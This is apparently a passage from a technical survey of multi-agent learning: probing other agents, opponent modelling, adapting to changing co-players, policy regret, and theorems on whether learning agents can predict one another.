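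Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, make the incentive to probe fade automatically. If v is the variance of the car's estimate of a driver's trait, such as aggressiveness, they define the car's clarity as

clarity = 1/(1 + v)

Clarity approaches 1 as the car becomes certain. The planner penalises each plan by λ × (1 − clarity), averaged over the plan's steps, which favours plans that reduce uncertainty. It also requires a safety margin that grows in proportion to v. An uncertain car therefore has more reason to probe but must do so from further away.

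They prove that the penalty can make the car accept at most λ × (1 − clarity) in extra planned cost, plus any error in solving the planning problem. As v falls from 4 to 0.25, clarity rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the limit falls from 0.8λ to 0.2λ. The proof assumes that the driver's trait stays fixed and that the car's uncertainty accurately reflects its errors. The limit applies to the cost the car calculates, not to the harm to the driver. The planner can also breach the safety margin if it accepts a further penalty.

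In 5,000 simulations, this car completed 94.6% of lane merges and collided in 1.2%, and it completed 93.2% of junction crossings and collided in 1.4%. These were the best results among the methods compared. More than one collision per hundred manoeuvres would be intolerable on a real road, although the simulated situations were presumably harder than everyday traffic.

A robot among many people can probe several of them at once. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) had a simulated robot move through groups of up to tens of people to estimate their personalities from how they walked around it. Compared with passive observation, probing cut the error of its estimates by 29.2% and its uncertainty by 79.9%. If the two measures are comparable, the robot's confidence grew more than its accuracy, and an overconfident robot may stop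 probing too soon. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that probing gains information at the expense of people's comfort, so they made the robot less aggressive. They also tested the method in a computer game with autistic participants, hoping to eventually use it for diagnosis. Unlike participants in such a study, passers-by can't agree to being probed.

All these cars and robots treat the response to a probe as honest. *Deception Game* (2023) describes a safety method for cases where the response may be deceptive. The robot plans for the worst plausible behavior from another agent, including attempts to mislead it about that agent's intentions. Designers set a threshold for how much the robot relies on its inferences. As the threshold approaches zero, the robot guards against every hypothesis, whatever the evidence. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) aims for guarantees that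 hold with high probability even when the robot's inferences about people are imperfect.

### When does knowing another agent's goal pay?

Even a successful probe may not be worth the risk if knowing the answer would hardly improve the learner's results. In their May 2027 conference paper, *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp measured how much a model of an opponent's goal helped in a foraging game. Two agents competed for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Reaching an item first earned 1 point, and arriving together earned each agent half a point. One map had five items close together in the centre, and the other had seven scattered behind walls. Fog hid everything more than two squares away in some games and more than five in others.

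Both maps were symmetrical, so two equally good players could each expect half the food. Petran and Edelkamp call this the value of the game, which is 2.5 items on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one.

The opponent model is a neural network that takes up to 50 of the learner's past observations and produces a heatmap showing the probability that the opponent is heading to each square. The learner receives the heatmap as an extra layer on its own map, alongside the walls and the food, so it can tell which items the opponent is likely to go for.

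To train the network, a program labelled every step of each finished game with the next item the opponent collected, or with the opponent's final position if it collected nothing more. These labels came from a complete record of the game, including what the fog had hidden from the learner. The learner didn't have this record while playing, but its training depended on it. An agent meeting strangers in the real world might never find out where they had been going.

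The learners trained against a scripted "greedy" forager that headed for the nearest food and turned away if it estimated that the learner was closer. On the sparse map, learners with the heatmap model recovered 95% of the game's value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog. Otherwise similar learners without it recovered 77% and 88%.

Those figures come from learners that used the next three rewards to judge each move. Learners that used only the next reward and an estimate of what would follow had more trouble, because food may be many steps away. On the sparse map in thin fog, all three of these learners without the model finished training below half of the game's value. Those with the model averaged about 90% of it, and no learner with the model collapsed on either map.

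Petran and Edelkamp then tested the learners against two unfamiliar opponents:

- **Another forager.** It picked a random item and kept going until the item was gone. On the sparse map, learners that had trained on three rewards kept a lead of 0.31 items in thick fog and 0.52 in thin fog over those without the model. The learner had never met this opponent, but the heatmap network had seen its style of play in early training, so the test says little about predicting a truly new kind of opponent.
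- **A tracker.** It saw through the fog, raced to the food nearest the learner and waited there to keep the learner away. The lead shrank to 0.12 items in thick fog and 0.02 in thin fog, too little to distinguish from chance.

Petran and Edelkamp attribute the difference to what each opponent's goal depends on. A forager is heading for a place that the learner can't otherwise identify, while a tracker's target depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. The tracker also gave up about 2.2 items of its own food to take about one from the learner.

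The lead also nearly disappeared on the dense map, where the model added at most 0.23 items whenever the ordinary learner had trained successfully. Losing a race to one item doesn't matter much when another is close by, so the learner gained little from knowing where the opponent was going.

To find out whether the learners actually used the heatmap, the researchers replaced it with zeros after training. The table gives the lead, in items, over the ordinary learner on the sparse map, for learners that had trained on three rewards:

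| Opponent | Fog | Lead with heatmap | Lead with blank heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy forager | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Unfamiliar forager | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Unfamiliar forager | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The learners relied on the heatmap, especially in thick fog. However, learners that had trained on one reward kept a lead of 0.28 to 0.92 items even when the heatmap was blank. The model had mostly helped these learners to train well, and they could do without much of its output afterwards.

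Several things weaken these conclusions. Each setting had only three training runs, and the learner had never seen a blank heatmap before, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. The heatmap also summarises a history that the ordinary learner didn't receive. In a separate comparison on the sparse map, both kinds of learner received a map of where they believed food and the opponent to be. Against the greedy forager, this cut the lead of learners with the model over ordinary learners from 0.96 to 0.04 items in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. A good memory can apparently replace much of the model when visibility is reasonable.

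Neither player could leave the game, and none of the opponents learned. The study therefore measures how much a model helps an agent that has to interact, but not what the agent loses in obtaining it.

### Does curiosity lead agents to interact?

A designer might try to avoid this calculation by making the learner curious. Other agents are hard to predict, so a learner rewarded for surprise might seek them out. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, tested this with two simulated agents on a circular track. An agent felt a buzz whenever it crossed the other agent, a stationary object, or a "shadow" that moved at a fixed distance from the other agent. Both agents felt the buzz only when they crossed each other directly, and they had no other way to tell what they had crossed.

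Each agent predicted whether it would feel a buzz at the next step. Its curiosity reward was highest when a confident prediction turned out to be wrong. Over five runs, this reward produced no overall preference for the other agent, although in a typical run the agents briefly favoured each other early on. Fernando and colleagues explain that an agent's predictions always have weak spots, so it can surprise itself by playing with a stationary object. Surprise is also a poor measure of the value of information, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent can use what it learns.

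Other rewards did bring the agents together. One rewarded an agent for copying the other's pattern of crossings and for being copied, and another for influencing the other agent and for being influenced by it. An object can't imitate or respond, so the agents could earn these rewards only from each other or, to a limited extent, from a shadow. The two agents always trained together, so the results don't show how they would treat an unfamiliar agent, let alone one that didn't share their interest in being understood.

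In a further test, one agent received a private signal indicating which half of the track its partner should occupy, and only that agent earned points when the partner was there. The partner learned to go where the other agent wanted with the rewards for mutual influence, but didn't cooperate without them. Removing only the reward for being influenced made the partner harder to guide. Fernando and colleagues present this as a way to get cooperation from an agent that gains nothing from the task, but a partner with harmful aims could exploit the same willingness to be led.

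## What becomes harder when the other agents keep changing?

The loss from a first meeting was small relative to what it revealed, because the partner's type never changed and one meeting showed how to treat that partner from then on. If the partner can change, both favourable and unfavourable information about it goes out of date.

### How co-players change

A co-player's behaviour may drift, as when a robot's software adjusts itself a little every night. It may switch suddenly, as when an engineer installs a new version. It may also change in response to the learner's actions, as drivers' behaviour does once they learn that a certain car always gives way. Drift and switches can happen whatever the learner does.

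*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts co-players by how fast their policies change. A co-player doesn't adapt if its learning rule produces the same policy whatever the history. It adapts slowly if its policy always changes by less than some small fixed amount from one round to the next, and abruptly if there is no such limit.

These categories leave out the cause of the change. If a co-player is adapting to the learner, whether slowly or abruptly, the learner has an extra problem because records of how the co-player responded to its old policy may not show how the co-player would respond to a new one.

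### Why Q-learning loses its guarantee

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the best-known reinforcement-learning algorithms. It keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation x and acting optimally afterwards. When the action yields a reward r and leads to situation x′, the learner updates the estimate:

new Q(x, a) = old Q(x, a) + α × [r + γ × max over b of Q(x′, b) − old Q(x, a)]

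The learning rate α sets how far each new result moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If the learner keeps trying every action in every situation and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the correct values. The proof assumes that the same action in the same situation always leads to each result with the same probability, which stops being true when co-players change.

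**Sudden switches.** Suppose a learner in the running example has met the same partner 1,000 times and earned 3 each time. If α is 1 divided by the number of meetings so far, and only the immediate reward counts, the learner's estimate is the average of its results. The partner then starts exploiting it. The average takes 400 bad meetings to fall to 1, the value of staying out. By then the learner has lost its entire gain over a learner that stayed out from the beginning.

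If the value of a meeting falls slowly and steadily from 3, an agent that averages all its past results will estimate a value halfway between 3 and the current one. Its estimate will not fall to 1 until a meeting is actually worth −1.

**Adaptation to the learner.** In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The learner's partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A Q-learner that keeps no record of the last round and tries both actions at random earns 1.5 on average when it cooperates and 3 when it defects. It therefore settles on defecting and then earns 1 a round.

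Including the learner's previous move in x fixes this last failure. Tit-for-tat then becomes a fixed feature of the environment, and the guarantee holds again. If γ is above 2/3, the learner will find that steady cooperation gives the highest return. But this works only because tit-for-tat's response depends only on that one move. For a partner that learns from the whole history, x would have to include all of that history, and the same situation would never occur twice.

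### Five responses and what each assumes

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues divide learning algorithms into five groups by how they deal with change:

| Response | Assumption | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The co-player's policy is fixed | The learner keeps using an outdated policy | Q-learning, fictitious play |
| Forget | Recent results are the best guide | The learner may converge slowly, and it discards useful evidence | WoLF-PHC, which varies its learning rate |
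| Respond to a target class | The co-player belongs to a known class | A strategy outside the class leaves the learner with a poor policy | Minimax Q-learning, which expects the worst case |
| Learn models | The co-player stays the same for long stretches | Changes come too often, or the co-player is reasoning about the learner | MDP-CL, which learns a new model after a switch |
| Theory of mind | The co-player reasons about the learner to a limited depth | The basic strategies are wrong, or the computation is too large | Interactive POMDPs |

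A learner that ignores change can become more confident in an outdated model. In one of the survey's examples, the partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma defects 75% of the time, so the learner rightly learns to defect. The partner then switches to tit-for-tat and copies the learner's defections. A learner that counts actions now sees even more defection than before and takes this as support for its old model. With the payoffs above, it earns 1 a round when it could earn 3 by cooperating.

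Forgetting old experience takes little computation and often works. If the Q-learner with 1,000 good meetings behind it had used a constant α of 0.1, four bad meetings would have been enough to drive it away instead of 400. But the same setting makes it overreact to chance bad meetings when nothing has changed. In a population where 80% of partners are cooperative, a meeting is worth 1.6 on average, but two bad ones in a row cut an estimate of 1.6 to about 0.5. The learner then avoids partners worth meeting, and without new meetings it can't correct its estimate.

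A learner that knows the likely strategies can avoid this trade-off. For example, it can assume that the partner switches at random between tit-for-tat and two other known strategies, and work out which one the partner is using. It would fail if the partner used a fourth strategy, just as a missing type misled the learner in the fair-dealing example.

Methods that reason more elaborately about a co-player's mind don't necessarily handle change better. Of the seven entries under theory of mind in the survey's catalogue, five are for co-players that don't adapt and the other two are for slow adaptation. By contrast, five of the seven entries under learning models allow for abrupt change. Albrecht and Stone explain that early modelling methods assumed fixed behaviour because tracking changes added complexity, and they still list changing behaviour among the field's open problems.

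### When to go back

In a variant of the running example, the partner draws a new type with probability s in each round. Half of all draws are cooperative. The learner knows s but doesn't see the draws.

After a good meeting, the partner will be cooperative next time unless it draws a new type and that type is exploitative, so the probability that it will be cooperative is 1 − s/2. The learner needs this probability to exceed 5/7, which requires s to be below 4/7. A learner can therefore keep meeting a good partner even if the partner redraws its type every other round on average.

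After a bad meeting, the partner can be cooperative again only if it has drawn a new type since. The probability n rounds later is

0.5 × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

This rises towards 0.5 but never reaches 5/7. A learner that looks only one round ahead will never go back, however long it waits and however fast partners change.

A learner that looks further ahead may go back, because finding the partner cooperative starts a run of good meetings. The run lasts 2/s meetings on average and gains 2 points each time over staying out. Sooner or later the partner turns exploitative, and the learner loses 5 points finding out. If p is the probability that the partner is cooperative when the learner returns, going back pays in the long run when

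2 × (2/s) × p > 5, or p > 5s/4

Since p is always below 0.5, this is possible only if s is below 0.4. The next table gives the best time to return after a bad meeting and the resulting average payoff per round over a very long game:

| Probability of a redraw (s) | Rounds before trying again | Chance that the partner is cooperative | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 23 | 0.19 | 1.77 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.34 | 1.49 |
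| 0.2 | 9 | 0.43 | 1.27 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.47 | 1.12 |

At s = 0.1, a learner that meets again eleven rounds after every bad meeting earns almost 50% more than one that has given up, even though each of these meetings, taken alone, has an expected payoff of −1.6.

Change therefore hurts both strategies. The learner that models its partner has a bad meeting at the end of every good run, because its model is then out of date. The learner that stays away misses the partner's improvements, and it misses most when change is rare, because good runs then last longest. The calculation's assumptions favour the returning learner, which knows s and suffers no lasting harm from a bad meeting. If a bad meeting lost it 100 points instead of 4, the condition would become p > 101s/4, which cannot be met unless s is below about 0.02.

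### Noticing a switch

A learner that can watch its partner deal with other agents may notice a change in the partner's behaviour before one of its own interactions with that partner goes wrong. How quickly it notices depends on whether it expected that the partner might change.

Suppose, as before, that cooperative partners deal fairly 90% of the time and exploitative ones 40%. The learner starts with even odds and has watched 40 dealings, 36 of them fair. If it assumes that types never change, it now puts the odds that this partner is cooperative at over a billion to one. If the partner then turns exploitative, each further dealing cuts those odds by a factor of about two on average, so it takes about 28 more dealings to bring q below 5/7.

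Now suppose that the learner allows a 1% chance that the partner changes type before each dealing. However good the record, q never rises above about 0.98 before the next dealing, because the partner might just have changed. One unfair dealing lowers q to 0.89, and a second in a row lowers it to 0.58, so the learner stays away. When a partner has turned exploitative, the learner takes fewer than five dealings on average to reach this point. It also raises a false alarm roughly once in every hundred dealings with a partner that is still cooperative, although a single fair dealing is then enough to restore its trust.

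Practical methods for tracking opponents that switch strategies have the same trade-off between slow detection and false alarms. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe several that learn a model of the opponent, check whether it still fits, and learn another when it doesn't. One of them, DriftER, has a guarantee about detecting switches. Another, BPR+, keeps its old models so that it doesn't have to relearn them if the opponent returns to an earlier strategy. All of these methods need the opponent to keep the same strategy long enough for the learner to model it, and none accounts for an opponent that times its switches by reasoning about the learner.

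### Regret when the partner responds

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned by always taking the best single action. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that the usual definition of regret is inadequate when the other side reacts to the learner's actions.

Ordinary regret takes the co-player's actual behaviour as given and asks what another action would have earned against it. Write x₁ to x_T for the learner's actions over T rounds, and u_t for its payoff in round t, which may depend on everything it has done so far. Then:

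ordinary regret = max over a of Σ u_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, a) − Σ u_t(x₁, …, x_t)

The comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the co-player responds to the learner's real actions while the learner secretly plays something else. Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which asks what the learner would have earned if it had played a from the start and the co-player had responded to that:

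policy regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(x₁, …, x_t)

Tit-for-tat shows how far apart the two can be. Over 100 rounds, a learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. The table compares this with always cooperating:

| Learner's actual play | Earned | Other action against the partner's actual moves | Other action played from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
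| Always defects | 104 | 3 | 300 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 | 104 |

The defector has no ordinary regret, because cooperating against a partner that had already decided to defect 99 times would have earned only 3. Its policy regret, however, is 196. The cooperator gets the best result a fixed action can achieve, yet its ordinary regret is 200. A designer who tuned a learner to reduce ordinary regret would push it towards the worse outcome.

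An algorithm can keep its ordinary regret low by making its own situation worse. Arora and colleagues describe one that finds an action that leads its opponent to make every option equally bad from then on, and then keeps repeating that action. Its regret stops growing because no other option would have done better after that point.

Policy regret is a fairer standard but much harder to meet. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep it low against every adaptive co-player. In their proof, the co-player picks one opening move and punishes the learner for the rest of the game if it opens that way. A learner that doesn't know which move this is has some probability p of choosing it, so its policy regret over T rounds is at least pT, which grows in proportion to the length of the game.

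If the co-player responds only to the learner's last m actions, the learner can simply play in blocks of B rounds, repeating one action throughout each block and judging it by its average payoff over the block. Only the co-player's responses in the first m rounds still depend on what the learner did before the block. Against tit-for-tat with blocks of ten, cooperating averages at least 2.7 and defecting at most 1.4, so the learner finds that cooperating is better.

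With payoffs between 0 and 1, and R(J) for the ordinary regret of the original algorithm over J rounds, the policy regret of the version with blocks is at most

B × R(T/B) + Tm/B + B

Longer blocks reduce the share of rounds affected by earlier actions, but leave fewer blocks to learn from. For a standard algorithm whose ordinary regret grows with the square root of T, the number of rounds, the best block length gives policy regret that grows with T to the power 2/3. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants, policy regret is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) builds on the same property, that the co-player's response settles after m episodes of the same policy, in games where players can't see the full state.

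### Which adaptive partners can be learned about?

The partner that punishes one opening move for ever may seem too spiteful to matter, so Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether learning becomes possible if the partner always forgives in the end. They consider partners with whom the learner's long-run average payoff from repeating any one action for ever does not depend on what happened before.

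Ordinary learning rules can behave this way. Suppose two players earn points only when they choose the same action, and the partner uses fictitious play. If the learner has played the first action for 1,000 rounds, the partner will switch to the second only after the learner has played it more than 1,000 times. A learner that tries the second action for 500 rounds earns nothing and may wrongly conclude that it is worthless. The number of rounds needed for a fair test grows with how long the game has already lasted.

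Loftin and Oliehoek prove that in some games with N actions, where N is at least 3, any learning algorithm has a forgiving partner against which it falls short of the best fixed action. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the average shortfall can come arbitrarily close to

½ × ((N − 2)/N)²

This is about 0.06 a round with three actions and 0.32 with ten. The partner in the proof keeps increasing how long the learner must commit before the partner's behaviour settles. A learner that eventually stops exploring may settle on the wrong action, and one that never stops may never wait long enough. The partner is designed to defeat one particular algorithm, so the result doesn't mean that a typical partner is this difficult. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt rationally towards the shared goal.

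Learning becomes harder when a game has many situations. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies repeated episodes in which a co-player responds to the learner's policies, and finds that limiting the co-player's memory is no longer enough to make learning practical. If the co-player changes its policy arbitrarily between episodes, the number of episodes needed to learn about it may grow exponentially with the length of each episode, even if it ignores the learner completely.

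Even if a co-player's way of responding never changes, its response to one policy may be unrelated to its response to any other, so trying one policy reveals nothing about the rest. With two actions, ten situations and five steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ policies to try, about a million billion.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora get round this by assuming that the co-player is consistent: if two of the learner's policies agree in a given situation at a given step, the co-player responds to both in the same way there. If the co-player also has bounded memory, policy regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. They argue that a self-interested co-player would naturally be consistent, but this is doubtful for one that plans ahead, since its best move at one step may depend on what the learner will do at the next. Their results allow for small inconsistencies, but each adds regret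 in proportion to the number of episodes.

Another approach is to assume that the co-player is also a cautious learner. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show that two players can both have low ordinary regret and low policy regret if their algorithms are stable, meaning that the last few moves hardly affect what they do next. Many standard algorithms are stable, but tit-for-tat isn't, and two stable learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma will end up defecting against each other. The paper's version of policy regret doesn't include this loss, because it is based only on what would have happened if a player had changed its last few moves.

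Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, allow co-players to react to recent moves. They compare the learner with the best strategy, which may respond to the history, and not just with the best fixed action. By this measure, two players that both use tit-for-tat have no lasting regret. Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can't keep regret low in general unless the comparison strategy changes slowly and both that strategy and the co-players partly forget the past.

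A player that remembers only the last round can still punish a single defection for ever. For example, a player that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round behaves exactly like Grim. After one defection it defects, and it then keeps defecting because each new round follows one in which it defected itself.

Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of old events to decay exponentially. If two histories share their last L rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is now a number below 1 that measures how well the player remembers. The resulting guarantees are narrower than they seem. One of their algorithms handles a simplified form of regret and needs γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. Even completely different histories may then change an action's probability only by a factor of 8/7,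 for example from 50% to 57%. This excludes tit-for-tat, which can change an action's probability from 0% to 100%.

Another of their algorithms works without the simplification when co-players change slowly. Its regret per round approaches zero only if the total amount of change grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the guarantee does not cover a co-player that keeps drifting at a steady rate. A third algorithm needs a solver for a problem that may be computationally intractable.

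### Learners that adapt one after another

These theorems apply to one learner facing a co-player whose way of responding meets some condition. In practice, developers often train several learners at once, so each learner's behaviour changes while the others are learning to respond to it.

In *Interaction-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents with Individual Goals*, Mohseni-Kabir, Isele and Fujimura (2019) found that agents learning together tend to learn one after another. By chance, one agent improves sooner and keeps repeating a partly successful behaviour. The other adapts to that behaviour, the first adapts in turn, and both may end up exploring only a poor part of what they could do. In one training run of a simple lane-changing task, one simulated car learned a successful policy first. The other adapted to it after about 800 rounds of training and always let it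 go ahead.

Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues tried training in two stages. Each agent first learned to reach its goal alone. They then froze that policy and trained a second network to adjust it in the presence of others. They compared this with a standard method in which the agents trained together from the start and each received the others' actions as extra input. The figures are percentages of test episodes in which the agents succeeded, averaged over five training runs. For the "strangers" columns, the researchers put together agents from different runs of the same method:

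| Task | Standard | Standard, strangers | Two stages | Two stages, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, fixed goals | 97.9 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Lane change, varied goals | 0 | – | 94.3 | 69.2 |
| Two robots crossing | 36.9 | 2.2 | 91.0 | 77.1 |
| Three robots crossing | 0 | – | 88.0 | 68.9 |

In the harder lane-change task, the standard method taught one car to reach its goal. The other car learned only to avoid collisions, although nobody had chosen that strategy for it, and it never reached its own goal.

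An agent's success can depend heavily on having a particular partner. When agents were paired with strangers, the standard method's success rate with two robots fell from 36.9% to 2.2%. A rigid convention can still work with strangers if they all happen to share it. In the easy lane-change task, the success rate barely fell because the car that started at the bottom went first in every run, and the car at the top always expected it to.

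The comparison somewhat favours two-stage training, because its agents could already reach their goals before they met other agents, and the researchers didn't match the amount of training. The strangers had also learned by the same method, so a new co-player might be less familiar than they were. Two-stage training also didn't always lead to equal roles, since with three robots the same one always arrived first.

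The hawks and doves in the 2025 grid experiment arose in a similar way. The difference between the aggressive agent and the timid one came from which happened to learn first, though an observer who saw only the finished policies might conclude that it was designed.

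## Can agents that model each other predict each other correctly?

When two simulated cars learned to change lanes together, one settled into a habit first, which gave the other something stable to learn. If neither agent settles and each acts on a prediction of the other, the predictions become circular. To predict agent B, agent A must predict what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects B to do.

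Matching pennies is the simplest game with this problem. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins a point from B if the coins match and loses one to B if they differ. Suppose A expects heads and so plays heads. If B foresees this, it plays tails. If A foresees that, it plays tails too, so B does better with heads, and A is back to expecting heads. An agent that models a fixed number of reasoning levels ends this cycle by assuming that its co-player reasons less deeply than it does, but if both agents assume this, at least one of them is wrong.

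The circle has an equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins. Each can then know the other's policy exactly, though not the next toss, and neither gains by changing its own. It is less clear whether agents that start out ignorant of each other can learn to reach this equilibrium.

### The grain of truth

A Bayesian agent begins with a probability for each policy its co-player might be following, where a policy includes whatever the co-player will learn along the way. The agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give the co-player's actual policy a positive probability, however small.

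Any positive probability is enough because the agent's prediction is a weighted average over policies. If the true policy starts with weight w, the agent gives any sequence of the co-player's actions at least w times its true probability. Suppose the true policy is deterministic and w is one in a million. Each time the agent gives the co-player's actual next action a probability of one half or less, its probability for the sequence so far at least halves. This can happen at most 19 times, since 20 halvings would take that probability below one in a million. More generally, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the agent's total prediction loss has an upper limit proportional to log(1/w).

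Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, applied this idea to players who are all learning about one another. Their theorem has four main premises:

- The players repeat the same game forever and value later payoffs less than earlier ones.
- Each player sees everyone's past actions and knows its own payoffs.
- Each player's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the others.
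- Each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

The players then learn to predict future play accurately, and their behaviour comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They don't need to know each other's payoffs, and their initial beliefs can differ widely.

The equilibrium may still be a bad one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player thinks the other will cooperate until some round t, or until someone defects, and then defect forever, where t may be any number or infinity. A player's best response is to cooperate until it thinks the other is about to defect, and then defect forever. This is a policy of the same kind, so the other player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, and both outcomes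 satisfy the theorem.

If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, the condition fails. A player that has defected against a tit-for-tat partner may want to cooperate again so that its partner does too, and no policy on the original list does that. Adding the missing policy doesn't necessarily help, as Meulemans and colleagues describe. If A adds B's best response to its list, A's beliefs change, and so may its own best response. B must then add A's new policy, which may change B's best response again. The lists have to contain the best responses to beliefs about the lists themselves. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies with this property.

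### Why open-minded players miss each other

An agent can't guarantee correct predictions by considering every possible policy. For any prediction rule, there is a co-player that plays tails whenever the rule assigns heads a probability above one half, and heads otherwise. The rule therefore never assigns the move actually played a probability above one half. Every learner fails to predict some policies, so its success depends on whether its co-player uses one of them.

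In many games it will, according to Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. If both players optimise and their beliefs are sufficiently diverse, each chooses a policy that the other was certain it would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, restates this as a conflict between three conditions on the policies that the players consider possible:

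- **Learnability.** If the co-player followed any policy on the learner's list, the learner would come to predict its actions.
- **Consistency.** Each player has a best response, at least approximately, among the policies that the other considers possible for it.
- **Diversity.** If a policy is on one player's list, a version with the actions relabelled is on the other's. For every policy that randomises, the list also includes a deterministic version of it.

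Fictitious play in matching pennies shows the conflict. Each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias, and estimates the bias by counting the other's past actions. The beliefs are learnable, because the counts would reveal the bias of a real coin. They are also diverse, because both players allow for every possible bias. But a player that thinks heads even slightly more likely than tails plays one action for certain, and the action depends on the counts so far. Neither player is tossing a coin, so neither player's policy is among those the other considers possible. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain that it is more sophisticated than its opponent.

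The general proof relies on what Nachbar calls an *evil twin*. Take any deterministic policy s that A might use in matching pennies. Both players see the same history, so B could follow a policy that works out what s will play next and plays the opposite. This policy is the evil twin of s, and A would lose every round against it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that B considers s possible for A. By diversity, the evil twin of s is among the policies that A considers possible for B.
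2. By learnability, if B used the evil twin, A would come to predict it. A would then see that s was losing every round, when tossing a fair coin would at least break even.
3. A best response to A's beliefs would change course at that point, but s doesn't. So s isn't a best response.
4. The same holds for every deterministic policy that B considers possible for A. It holds for the randomising ones too, because a randomising policy is a best response only if its deterministic versions are. Consistency therefore fails.

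An exact copy of a deterministic policy is its evil twin, even without being hostile, if the two players do well only when they choose different actions. For example, two robots with the same software may meet at a narrow doorway, where one must go and the other must wait. They may both move forward, then both back off, and neither gets through for as long as they follow the same rule.

Nachbar proves the conflict for two kinds of repeated game. In the first, neither player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and the conflict arises when both players are impatient enough. In the second, the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a fixed action is below the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to, and the conflict arises at any level of patience. In matching pennies, for example, any fixed action risks −1, but a player that knows its opponent's probabilities can expect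 at least 0. Rock-Paper-Scissors and many coordination games also meet this second condition. The 2003 version of the theorem covers players that randomise and players that only approximately optimise.

This conflict does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is the better action in any single round, so always defecting is a simple best response for a sufficiently impatient player. The other player can easily include that policy in its list.

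The theorem also doesn't mean that prediction usually fails. In his 1996 draft of the first paper, Nachbar writes that failure can't be ruled out, but he doesn't claim that it is likely. His diversity condition ignores payoffs, and he accepts that a sensible player might use payoffs to exclude some policies. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that the learnability requirement is too strong, because players only need to be able to learn each other's optimal play, not everything they consider possible. With this change, Bayesian learners can reach equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Correct prediction therefore looks more achievable for two robots that both want to get through a doorway than for two players that each profit from surprising the other.

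### When payoffs are slightly uncertain

Nachbar's argument depends on how players form their beliefs, so a better way of forming them might avoid it. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, remove that hope for some games. They place no restrictions on the players' starting beliefs, learning rules or patience, but they do assume the following:

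- The game is close to a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to use all their actions with positive probability, as in matching pennies.
- Before play begins, chance shifts each payoff by a small amount, drawn from a continuous range. Each player sees only its own payoffs.
- The players optimise exactly.
- They learn about each other only from observed actions.

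If the range is small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of its forecasts of the other's next-round action probabilities goes to zero, which still allows occasional bad forecasts.

The reason is easiest to see when the players care only about the current round. Suppose two such players in matching pennies predict each other well, and each is about to play a particular action for certain. Each then knows roughly what the other will do, and one of them would do better by switching. At least one player must therefore be about to randomise.

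A player that always maximises its expected payoff randomises only between actions with exactly equal expected payoffs. Suppose A earns 1.1 for matching the other player on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 for a mismatch. If A expects the other player to choose heads with probability p, heads is worth 2.1p − 1 to A and tails is worth 1 − 2p. These are equal only when p is 20/41, or about 0.488. At p = 0.49, A plays heads for certain.

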